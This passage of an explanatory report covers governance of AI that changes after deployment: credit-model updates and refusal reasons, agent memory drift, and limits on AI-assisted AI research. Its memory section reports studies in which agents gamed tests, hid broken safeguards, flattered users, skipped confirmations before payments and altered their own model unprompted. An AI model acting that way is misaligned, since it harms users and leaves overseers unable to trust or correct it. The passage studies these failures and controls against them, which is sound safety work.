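| Retraining on newer loans, with the same inputs | Test the new version and the last fully validated one on loans that neither has seen |
| A new input, such as rent payments | Review the reason for adding it, repeat all tests and update the reasons given for refusals |
| Use of a personal-loan model for car loans | Validate the model for car loans |
| Replacement of the vendor's model | Validate it as a new model |

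The first row uses a fixed reference so that small losses cannot build up unnoticed, as they could in the brain tumour model. Only the third row has a close counterpart in SR 26-2, which recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use.

Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC framework, a bank may reassess each use of generative AI before deployment and again after a material change. Because some vendors update their models continuously, the framework also suggests adjusting the frequency of checks to the rate of change. That is reasonable, but a bank can do it only if the vendor announces its updates.

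### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. It applies to online lenders as well as banks. Under Regulation B, which sets out the details, a lender has 30 days after an application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. *Reg B adverse action* quotes the regulation as saying that it is not enough to cite the lender's "internal standards or policies" or to say that the applicant's score was too low.

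The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers the regulation, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that a lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, for example, the lender must name it, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

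In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, two of which covered the letters lenders send to explain a refusal. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Under that circular, lenders could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists Circular 2023-03, on the misuse of sample forms that offer a checklist of reasons.

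The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not dispute what the documents said, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The main point of the 2023 circular also remains in an appendix to the regulation. CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the appendix still says that ticking the closest reason on a form is not enough if the lender actually used a different one. The withdrawal removed a plain statement that complexity is no excuse, but lenders would find it hard to argue the opposite from the remaining text.

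### Refused by version 2

Suppose a bank's model gives applicants points for four factors, and the bank accepts anyone with at least 200 points. An applicant would have scored 205 under version 1. The bank has since released version 2, which gives the same applicant 190, so the bank refuses the loan.

| Factor | Version 1: applicant | Version 2: applicant | Version 2: average of people who just passed | Version 2: average of all applicants |
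|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 55 | 55 | 57 | 80 |
| Debts relative to income | 50 | 48 | 55 | 60 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 57 | 41 | 50 |
| Recent credit applications | 50 | 30 | 49 | 53 |
| **Total** | **205** | **190** | **202** | **243** |

The CFPB's commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons for refusal in more than one way. One is to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed. The applicant's largest shortfalls are 19 points for recent credit applications and 7 for debts, so the lender could list "number of recent credit applications" and "debts relative to income" in the letter.

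Another accepted method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. Payment history then has the largest shortfall, at 25 points, followed by recent applications at 23 and debts at 12. Both letters would be lawful, though they would give the applicant different ideas about what to improve first.

The bank does not have to compare the versions for the applicant, so it need not disclose that version 1 would have approved the loan, or that the applicant lost 20 points because version 2 penalizes recent applications more heavily. Payment history earned 55 points both times, so it cannot explain why the decision changed, yet the second letter lists it first. An applicant can therefore receive accurate reasons and still face update opacity.

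But the letter must describe version 2. If the bank updated the model but not the software that writes its letters, that software would still use 50 points for recent applications and might leave out the main reason for refusal. The bank would then be violating Regulation B, even if version 2 were an excellent model.

Applicants never see how two versions of a model compare, so someone inside the bank should compare them. Before release, a validator could run both versions on last year's applications and examine everyone whom only version 2 refuses. Many might be careful borrowers who had applied to several lenders to find the best rate. The bank could then count all of a borrower's applications made within two weeks as one. Individual refusal letters would not have shown the need for this correction.

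Choosing the reasons for a refusal is harder when a model does not simply add up points. In a neural network, recent applications might matter only for people with short credit histories, so they are not worth a fixed number of points. The bank could replace each of the applicant's answers in turn with a typical one, rerun version 2 and see which replacement raises the score most. But changing one answer at a time can miss factors that matter only in combination. Regulation B permits other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two described above.

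### Does a human in the loop give real control?

Many banks plan to have a person review an AI system's decisions. The OCC framework distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can step in. Morrison Foerster reports that the choice may depend on how serious and reversible a mistake would be, how independently the system acts and how many decisions it makes.

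Financial regulators disagree about how far to rely on human review. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, considered retaining overall accountability more important than human review.

An employee who reviews 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If 95% of the refusals are correct, someone who confirms every refusal without reading it will be right 95% of the time, so a high rate of agreement with the model does not show that the reviews are careful. The bank could test its reviewers by secretly adding refusals that it knows to be wrong. Catching 18 out of 20 would show that a reviewer exercises some control, whereas a reviewer who caught only 2 would mostly be adding delay.

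Even a careful reviewer will struggle to notice a faulty update, because the fault may appear only across hundreds of decisions, like the gradual decline that incident reports miss. An executive responsible for the model can order a comparison of both versions and withdraw version 2. A reviewer is more useful for unusual cases, such as an applicant whose debts were run up by someone who stole their identity.

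Human review can also change which reasons a lender must give for refusing a loan. Under the CFPB's commentary, if an applicant passes the scoring stage but an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the employee considered. If the score is borderline and the employee refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages. The bank therefore needs a record of the employee's reasoning, which would also help an examiner judge whether the review was real.

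An accountable executive may still learn of a problem only after thousands of refusals. It also has to be clear who is responsible. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint from Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, that the OCC framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. The framework suggests that banks name accountable executives but does not require it. Requiring banks to name one, and to give that person regular comparisons between versions of the system, would probably protect applicants better than requiring an employee to approve every refusal.

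### Do explanation duties keep better models out?

Some bankers worry that having to explain their models' decisions will make the models less accurate. *Banks fear Fed crackdown on AI models* reported in 2021 that a request for information from regulators had raised fears of new rules that would hold back promising credit models. If a more accurate model could accept 200 more people out of every 10,000 at the same default rate, banning it would also hurt borrowers, by denying loans to people who would have repaid them. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top bank regulator, argues that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should choose their own uses for it, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Bowman*.

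Better Markets has called for independent audits of lending models and a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI. Regulation B already gives applicants most of that explanation. Independent audits would be a larger change, because SR 26-2 lets banks validate their own models.

How much accuracy lenders lose by requiring explanations depends on how accurate interpretable models can be, meaning models simple enough for a person to follow how they reach a score. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data. Several complex methods, especially combinations of different models, predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the industry's standard method, which adds up weighted factors. But other interpretable models can be more accurate than logistic regression. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held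 a contest to explain complex models, using data on home-equity loans. A team led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin instead built an interpretable model and reported that it was about as accurate as the complex ones.

The evidence suggests that a well-designed interpretable model loses little accuracy on ordinary loan applications. But Rudin is a prominent advocate of interpretable models, and a single set of loan data cannot settle the question. Both studies also used conventional credit records. The loss could be larger for a model that uses thousands of bank transactions, where a short list of factors may not explain the score.

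Regulation B also requires less than the bankers' objection implies. A lender must give accurate principal reasons for a refusal, but it does not need a model that anyone can follow from start to finish, so it can use a complex model if it can identify those reasons reliably. It can also use a complex model to discover a pattern, such as that several applications in the same fortnight are harmless, and then build that pattern into a simpler model. A bank that still believes the duty makes its models less accurate can test simple and complex models on the same past applicants and show examiners the difference.

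## AI agents that change through memory and tools

An AI agent can start behaving differently while its model stays the same, because its notes, saved procedures, tools and standing instructions can change. This can happen without a new version of the agent, whereas a bank that replaces its scoring model has an old and a new version that a validator can run on the same applications.

### Five weeks in an accounts department

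Suppose a wholesaler gives its accounts staff an agent that reads email, checks invoices and drafts payments.

| Week | What happens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asks before deleting an old spreadsheet. An accountant tells it not to bother, and it writes a note: "Do not ask for confirmation." | Memory |
| 2 | After matching 50 invoices to orders, the agent saves its method as a skill, a procedure it can reuse. The skill compares names and amounts but not bank accounts. | Skills |
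| 3 | The IT department connects the agent to the payment system, so it can send payments as well as draft them. | Tools |
| 4 | The vendor shortens the standing instructions and drops a line about unusual payments. | Instructions |
| 5 | An invoice arrives with a familiar supplier's name and a new account number. The agent pays €40,000 without asking. | Nothing |

An inspector who compared the model's fingerprints from weeks 1 and 5 would find no difference. If the inspector tested the model with an empty memory, it would probably ask about the new account. Reviewing each change separately might not help either, because the loss depends on several changes together. Without the connection made in week 3, for example, the agent could only have drafted the payment.

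An experiment in *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) produced a note like the one from week 1. A user told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete some benchmark results without checking first, and the model recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation". In a later session, the researchers asked it to apply settings that would have sent a simulated payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account. The model applied them in all ten trials with the note and in none of the ten without it.

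### Products that remember and products that retrain

Several widely used products learn across sessions in this way. In June 2026, OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT's memory system, which it calls "dreaming". *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the system carries context between chats and revises its memories over time. Paying users in the United States got the upgrade first, with free users to follow. Anthropic offers developers a tool that lets Claude read and write files across sessions. OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, keeps its memory in plain text files that it edits itself.

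None of this changes the model's parameters. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a leading model's parameters are frozen once it is deployed, so telling a chatbot it did well has no effect on them. The developer may still collect this feedback and use it to train a later version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Cursor's coding products come closest to continuous updating. Composer can get new parameters every five hours. Tab is an earlier model that suggests code as the user types, and Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting data for the next takes 1.5 to 2 hours. One Tab update made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous version, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Both models learn through retraining, not online learning. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organisations, which would multiply the number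 of models to test.

No major general-purpose assistant is publicly known to update its parameters during a conversation. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* attributes companies' caution to a lack of trust. Before allowing routine updates, a company needs to know that it can protect private data, prevent forgetting, detect faults and undo a bad change. The article predicts that such learning will begin with high-volume work that gives clear feedback. Cursor's products fit that description well.

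In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model examined its own failures on maths problems and edited its parameters directly. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights*, reports that the model's accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes controlled experiments in which a coding agent changed the model it ran on during routine maintenance without being told to. Irregular recommends controls on both the decision to make such a change and the approval of the result.

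### The case for governing more than the model

In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues argued that AI governance focuses too much on testing models before release. That approach works if a model's abilities depend mainly on the data and computing power used to train it. They call improvements from other sources "non-model gains" and describe three kinds.

Inference gain comes from using more computing power to answer each question. In one cited example, a small model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, by using a technique for applying extra computation. Systems gain comes from what developers build around a model, such as tools, instructions and teams of cooperating agents. Asset gain comes from restricted resources such as classified data, and its size is hard to estimate because the model's developer usually cannot test with those resources.

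Goemans and colleagues treat continual learning separately, as a problem that may become prominent later. They define it as a model's ability to gain and use knowledge throughout its lifetime, which typically requires its parameters to change. Such a model could become unsafe by losing its safety training or because a malicious user fed it bad data. They suggest monitoring models after release but say that much depends on how developers implement continual learning.

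This account probably treats too much of the problem as a future one. The wholesaler's agent already gains knowledge and adapts to its users, though its parameters never change. The agent's notes and skills fit best under the paper's definition of systems gain, which also covers tools that a human engineer has chosen and tested, but nobody chose or tested the note from week 1.

The paper proposes four additions to the governance of models:

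- **System governance** gives responsibilities to companies that build significantly more capable products on top of a model.
- **Entity governance** concerns an organisation's own policies, committees and accountability.
- **Agent governance** limits what agents may access and makes their actions traceable, for example through a unique identifier for each agent.
- **Cloud governance** would look for misuse in the data centres where models run, but faces serious privacy and legal obstacles.

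One objection is that the underlying model still determines what any system built on it can do. The paper acknowledges that many impressive systems, including Big Sleep, used leading models, but says its proposals should complement model testing, not replace it. The objection is even weaker in the wholesaler's case, because the model could already send payments and the note only made it less careful.

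Critics also say that the alternatives are premature and would produce a patchwork of burdensome rules. Goemans and colleagues answer that waiting for the present approach to fail would leave governments unprepared. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if responsibility moved to companies that build on its models. The paper does, however, keep a large role for model developers. EU law has not settled the matter, because the Commission has yet to explain which changes count as creating a new system.

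### Do agents become less safe with experience?

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, coined the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They tested changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, meaning the sequence of steps it follows. In each of these three experiments, the agent's parameters stayed fixed:

| What changed | Agent and experience | Safety measure | Before | After |
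|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B, three rounds of fixing software | Refused to write harmful code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B, 20 rounds of improving its steps for coding | Refused to write harmful code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Memory | Seven models, records of past sales, service, medical and financial cases | Acted against the user's or company's interests | 0% | 71.8% on average |

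The first result is striking because the agent had only summarised strategies for repairing software. In the third experiment, the models copied whatever had earned good ratings in their histories. When a person had been shot, one medical agent offered them reassurance and advice to breathe deeply. But the researchers wrote these histories by hand to contain a misleading pattern, so the 71.8% is not an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

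In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, such a pattern formed suddenly. The agent's behaviour was stable for the first 50. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By the 60th conversation, its safety had collapsed.

Agents that made their own tools also acted unsafely. In 25 pairs of tasks, eight models created a tool for a harmless job and then faced a similar job with a security risk, which they handled unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The main results do not include agents that started the second job from scratch, so they do not show how much of the risk came from reuse. Self-training, which does change a model's parameters, also made every tested model less safe. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

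Showing that memory causes a decline over months is harder, because the agent's work also changes over that time. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the emails of an employee at Enron, the American energy company, from the period before its collapse. Violations accumulated with and without memory, partly because the emails grew more sensitive.

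The researchers therefore ran a controlled test, replaying about 4,000 invented interactions at a medical practice and about 4,000 at a university office. Every 200 interactions, they froze the agent's memory and had it answer the same 40 requests with and without that memory. They counted a violation only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content came from the stored material, such as one patient's details in a reply to another patient.

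With memory systems that searched widely through past interactions, the violation rate typically rose as the history grew, reaching 30–50%. It stayed at about 10–20% with short-term memory, which keeps only recent material. The researchers had picked requests that caused trouble in a pilot, but a random selection showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The trend also persisted when they shuffled the order of the interactions, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its sequence.

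A second test used OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with four language models. The researchers hid passwords in the agents' files and checked whether 20 routine programming jobs exposed them. Exposure increased with the amount of harmless memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. The numbers are small, however. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw (2 of 20 jobs) and 30% on SecLaw (6 of 20).

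Not every experiment finds a decline in safety. In *The Misattribution Gap* (2026), which is mainly about deliberate attacks on memory, the control agents accumulated only harmless material, and their safety rose slightly, to about 1.14 times its starting level. The content of an agent's memory and the way it remembers therefore seem to matter as much as whether it has a memory at all.

Studies disagree about whether summaries are safer than detailed records. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with harmless personal memories complied with harmful requests more often than agents without memory, and that the increase was smallest in a system that stores abstract memories. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found more violations in systems that often retrieve summaries. In one of their examples, a system merged two employees' severance payments, £15,000 and £25,000, into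 a general range, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000. The two studies measure different harms, so both may be right. A summary that leaves out private details can also leave out the fact that a payment was for one person only.

Liang and colleagues compared summaries and full records directly. They had five Claude models perform minor programming chores while a user waived confirmation, then gave them 200 simulated high-stakes requests that called for a question to the user first. The models received no memory, a transcript of the chore or the note they had written about it. The figures show how often each model acted without asking:

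| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Notes did more damage than transcripts for most of the models, because the notes turned a remark about one chore into a general rule. A transcript keeps the remark in context, but some models still generalised from it.

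Newer models did better here, but not in every test. In another experiment, models spent ten sessions correctly updating software tests that had gone out of date. They then worked on cases where a correct test failed because a safeguard was broken, such as a permission check that gave strangers an administrator's powers. Sonnet 5 hid the fault by changing the test in 3% of cases without memory and in 82% with its notes. The rate rose from 36% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and from 0% to 5% for Fable 5, although a safety filter ended many of Fable 5's sessions early. On a separate benchmark of impossible programming tasks, notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%.

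Memory can also produce the kind of flattery that OpenAI accidentally trained into GPT-4o. With notes in memory about users who had asked for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. All these scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so they cannot show how often agents fail in real work, but they do show that ordinary requests can cause failures without an attacker.

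### Controls on what an agent remembers

Versioned memory means saving dated copies of an agent's notes, skills, tools and instructions together with the model version. An auditor at the wholesaler could then restore the agent's state from week 5, see whether it sends the payment again, and remove one change at a time to find the cause. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used frozen copies of memory in their experiments, so the method is practical. None of these studies tested whether keeping versions makes an agent safer, and versioning alone only makes the agent auditable. It also creates a privacy risk, because a customer's details may survive in older copies after someone deletes them from the current memory.

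A company could also require an agent to get a person's permission before writing to its memory. None of these studies tested this, but Liang and colleagues' results suggest that reading each note would catch only some of the notes that lead to unsafe actions. They rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, and a careful reviewer could reject many of those. But even the notes that looked narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. Reviewing every note would also take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

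Asking permission when the agent uses a note may therefore work better. Liang and colleagues propose storing each preference with the circumstances in which the user expressed it, and asking the user before the agent relies on that preference to take an irreversible action. They have not tested this. Asking would bring back some of the interruptions users wanted to avoid, but only before irreversible actions.

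Shao and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, telling agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. The coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and unsafe choices in the customer and medical cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Neither result restored the original level of safety. For outside tools, an instruction to check for danger raised one model's refusal rate for software containing hidden malicious code from 7% to 69%, but the model still failed to refuse almost a third.

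Repeated safety tests should use the same requests each time and compare the results with the agent's original behaviour, because small losses can add up, as they did for the brain tumour model. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that an agent losing 1% of its safety in each round of self-improvement would retain about 60% after 50 rounds. Real declines can be less regular. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of the broken safeguards after five sessions of repairing tests, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure is based on six sets of notes, so some of the variation may be due to chance, but a company that tested only after the fifth session would have missed the higher rates found later.

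If a company gave 500 employees their own assistants and tested each assistant with 40 requests a week, the tests would produce 20,000 answers a week. The tests would also have to use employees' private notes, which the answers might repeat. With automated scoring, fewer people would see this material, but the privacy risk would remain.

A monitor that checks what the agent retrieves from memory before it answers needs no separate test sessions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that caught 97% of violations in the medical data and 98% in the university data. Its published scores imply that about half of its medical warnings and three-fifths of its university warnings were false. If the agent ignored its memory after every warning, it would often lose information it could have used safely.

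Expiry deletes memories after a set time. The steady results for short-term memory are the best evidence for it, though that experiment compared memory systems and did not test expiry itself. An agent with expiring memory may forget a customer's preferences, or a useful warning such as "always check new account numbers". Expiry also leaves recent notes in place, and in the broken-safeguard experiment a single earlier session was enough for Sonnet 5 to hide more than half of the faults.

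Rollback should in principle work well for memory, because the underlying model has not changed. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the same models were usually careful when they had no notes. But they did not test restoring an earlier memory in a working product. If the wholesaler restored its agent's notes to their state before week 1, it would still have to remove the faulty skill and the connection to the payment system separately. The agent would also lose the useful things it had learned since.

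The wholesaler can protect itself more reliably against this particular loss by having its payment system block payments to any new account number until an employee has confirmed the number by phone, regardless of what is in the agent's notes. Payments to new suppliers would take a little longer, but the safeguard would work as long as the agent cannot change the payment system's rules.

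## Company limits on AI that helps build its successor

The largest AI companies use their newest models to help develop the next ones, and they do not need a regulator's permission. A flaw in a model that writes training code or selects training data could carry over into its successor and every later version, so it could spread further than a careless note in one agent's memory. If each generation also speeds up work on the next, as in recursive self-improvement, people have less and less time to check each version. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own rules for this work and can change them.

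### What the published measures count

The measure companies quote most often is the share of code that AI writes. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code Anthropic adds to its production software. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies.

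OpenAI has also published results on tasks taken from its own work. Its 2025 safety report on GPT-5 included a test of whether the model could reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers, and another based on 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5 did far better on the first. Newer models have surpassed these scores, but the gap shows that a model can be good at writing code and still be poor at working out why a project is stuck.

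Other measures come from Anthropic's staff and from outside evaluators, and they give very different answers:

| Measure | Result at Anthropic, 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | "Large majority" | Choosing experiments and judging the results |
| Staff's estimates of their own speed | About 12 times faster | Whether the company's models improve any faster |
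| Speed of research compared with working without AI | Significantly faster, but less than twice as fast (August) | Direct evidence, since nobody can observe Anthropic without AI |
| Growth in test scores compared with earlier growth | About 1.9 times | Open-ended work, and causes other than AI |

Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji.

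Faster coding speeds up a research project only as far as the rest of the project allows. If coding takes up a share f of the project's time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/k]

If coding used to take half of a project's time and is now 12 times faster, the whole project is 1.85 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the project would be at most twice as fast, because researchers would still have to choose the experiment, wait for chips to run it and interpret the result.

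Faster coding also changes which experiments people run. One researcher at Anthropic said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Suppose a team used to test its ten best ideas each month, and two of them worked. With AI it tests 100, and AI writes 90% of the code. The extra 90 ideas are less promising, so only three of them work. The team now has five successes a month instead of two, a much smaller increase than the tenfold rise in experiments. The share of code that AI writes can also understate its contribution, since one good suggestion about training may help more than thousands of lines of routine code.

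### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October 2026 examining how fast Anthropic was progressing. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, METR added that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it.

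Part of the evidence was an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it was.

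If the figure were 1.1, there would be almost nothing to explain, so the benchmarks alone do not establish that research has doubled in speed. METR also relied on internal evidence, but it discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR noted that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

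METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that roughly 80% of the increase was due to AI. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Taken at face value, METR's figures are compatible with Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without the additional AI help would have been 1.2, so that help made research about 1.7 times faster. Comparing with a company that used no AI would give a higher number, because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI in 2024. A company can truthfully report different speed-ups depending on what it compares itself with, so it needs to choose one comparison before it sets a limit.

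### Three definitions of dangerous capability

All three companies have a framework that names levels of ability in AI research at which they will take precautions. They revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version:

| | Anthropic (February 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI compresses two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018–2024, into one | "High": as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. "Critical": fully automated research, or a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "Acceleration": AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. "Automation": AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
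| Promise | Publish reports that assess the risk and explain the safeguards | High: stronger security. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are specified | Stronger security at each level, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |
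| Outside checks | Reviewers such as METR, though Anthropic can redact what they publish | Outside testers, when OpenAI considers deeper testing necessary | Google aims to inform governments of serious unmitigated risks |

The same acceleration could have very different consequences at the three companies. A doubling of research speed would put a company at or near Anthropic's threshold. At Google DeepMind it might count as "substantial", which is open to interpretation. It would fall far short of OpenAI's time-based test for "Critical", which would require a model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 to take four, with that pace sustained for several months.

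OpenAI's version has the clearest promise to stop, but it lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully add to overall risk.

The thresholds are also becoming harder to apply. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with public models. Companies therefore rely more on judgement and staff surveys, and METR has criticised Anthropic's use of both. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did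 not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey had too few participants and its questions lacked detail.

### How Anthropic reached a threshold that no longer required a pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026 and now relies on published goals for its safety work, regular risk reports and recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large AI developers that break their own published safety frameworks, but a company can avoid the fine by changing its framework first.

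The effect of the change became clearer in August, when Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower, but it also considered it plausible that it had exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

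METR (2026) agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by late November, Anthropic had said it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research.

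When estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, a company can easily convince itself that it is still below 2. A safer rule would apply the precautions as soon as the plausible range includes the threshold, and lift them only if the company can show that it is below the threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to act in August at the latest. Even then, the February policy would have required it to explain the risk and the safeguards, but not necessarily to stop anything.

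### The measures of 30 November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for a law to slow the most advanced AI and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. Three of its measures restrict new models at different stages:

| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | What can continue | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next generation, for at least six weeks, until January | Other research, with existing models | Better security for the model's parameters, and better alignment |
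| Release pause | General release of new frontier models, until its misuse filters improve | Use by employees | Keep customers from using the models for harm |
| 14-day wait | Use of a model that advances the frontier for research on future models | Testing and other work | Slow the cycle in which each model helps build the next |

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The timing of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay makes sense for security, because nobody can steal parameters that do not exist yet, and the company could not recall stolen ones. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. If Anthropic decides in January that security and alignment still fall short, it will wait longer.

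The release pause applies to models that Anthropic has already trained. Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers, the filters meant to detect requests for help with things like hacking, were not good enough for more capable models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats this pause and the training delay as one measure, but the release pause ends when a condition is met, not on a set date. The release pause alone does not slow AI research, since employees can still use a model that customers cannot buy. Anthropic also says it separately limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

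Only the 14-day wait deals directly with AI that helps build its successor. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, says it may become longer, and proposes that a law start with 60 to 90 days. The wait draws a line between ordinary help, such as code for filtering data, and a future in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding.

Outsiders could use the wait to examine the model. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". But METR's assessment of the company took 11 weeks, so a similar one could finish in 90 days but not in 14. In 14 days, evaluators could probably repeat a fixed set of tests and compare the results with the previous model's.

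Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. This may matter as much as the delays, because six weeks are of little use without people to do the safety work.

### Why six weeks may amount to two or three days

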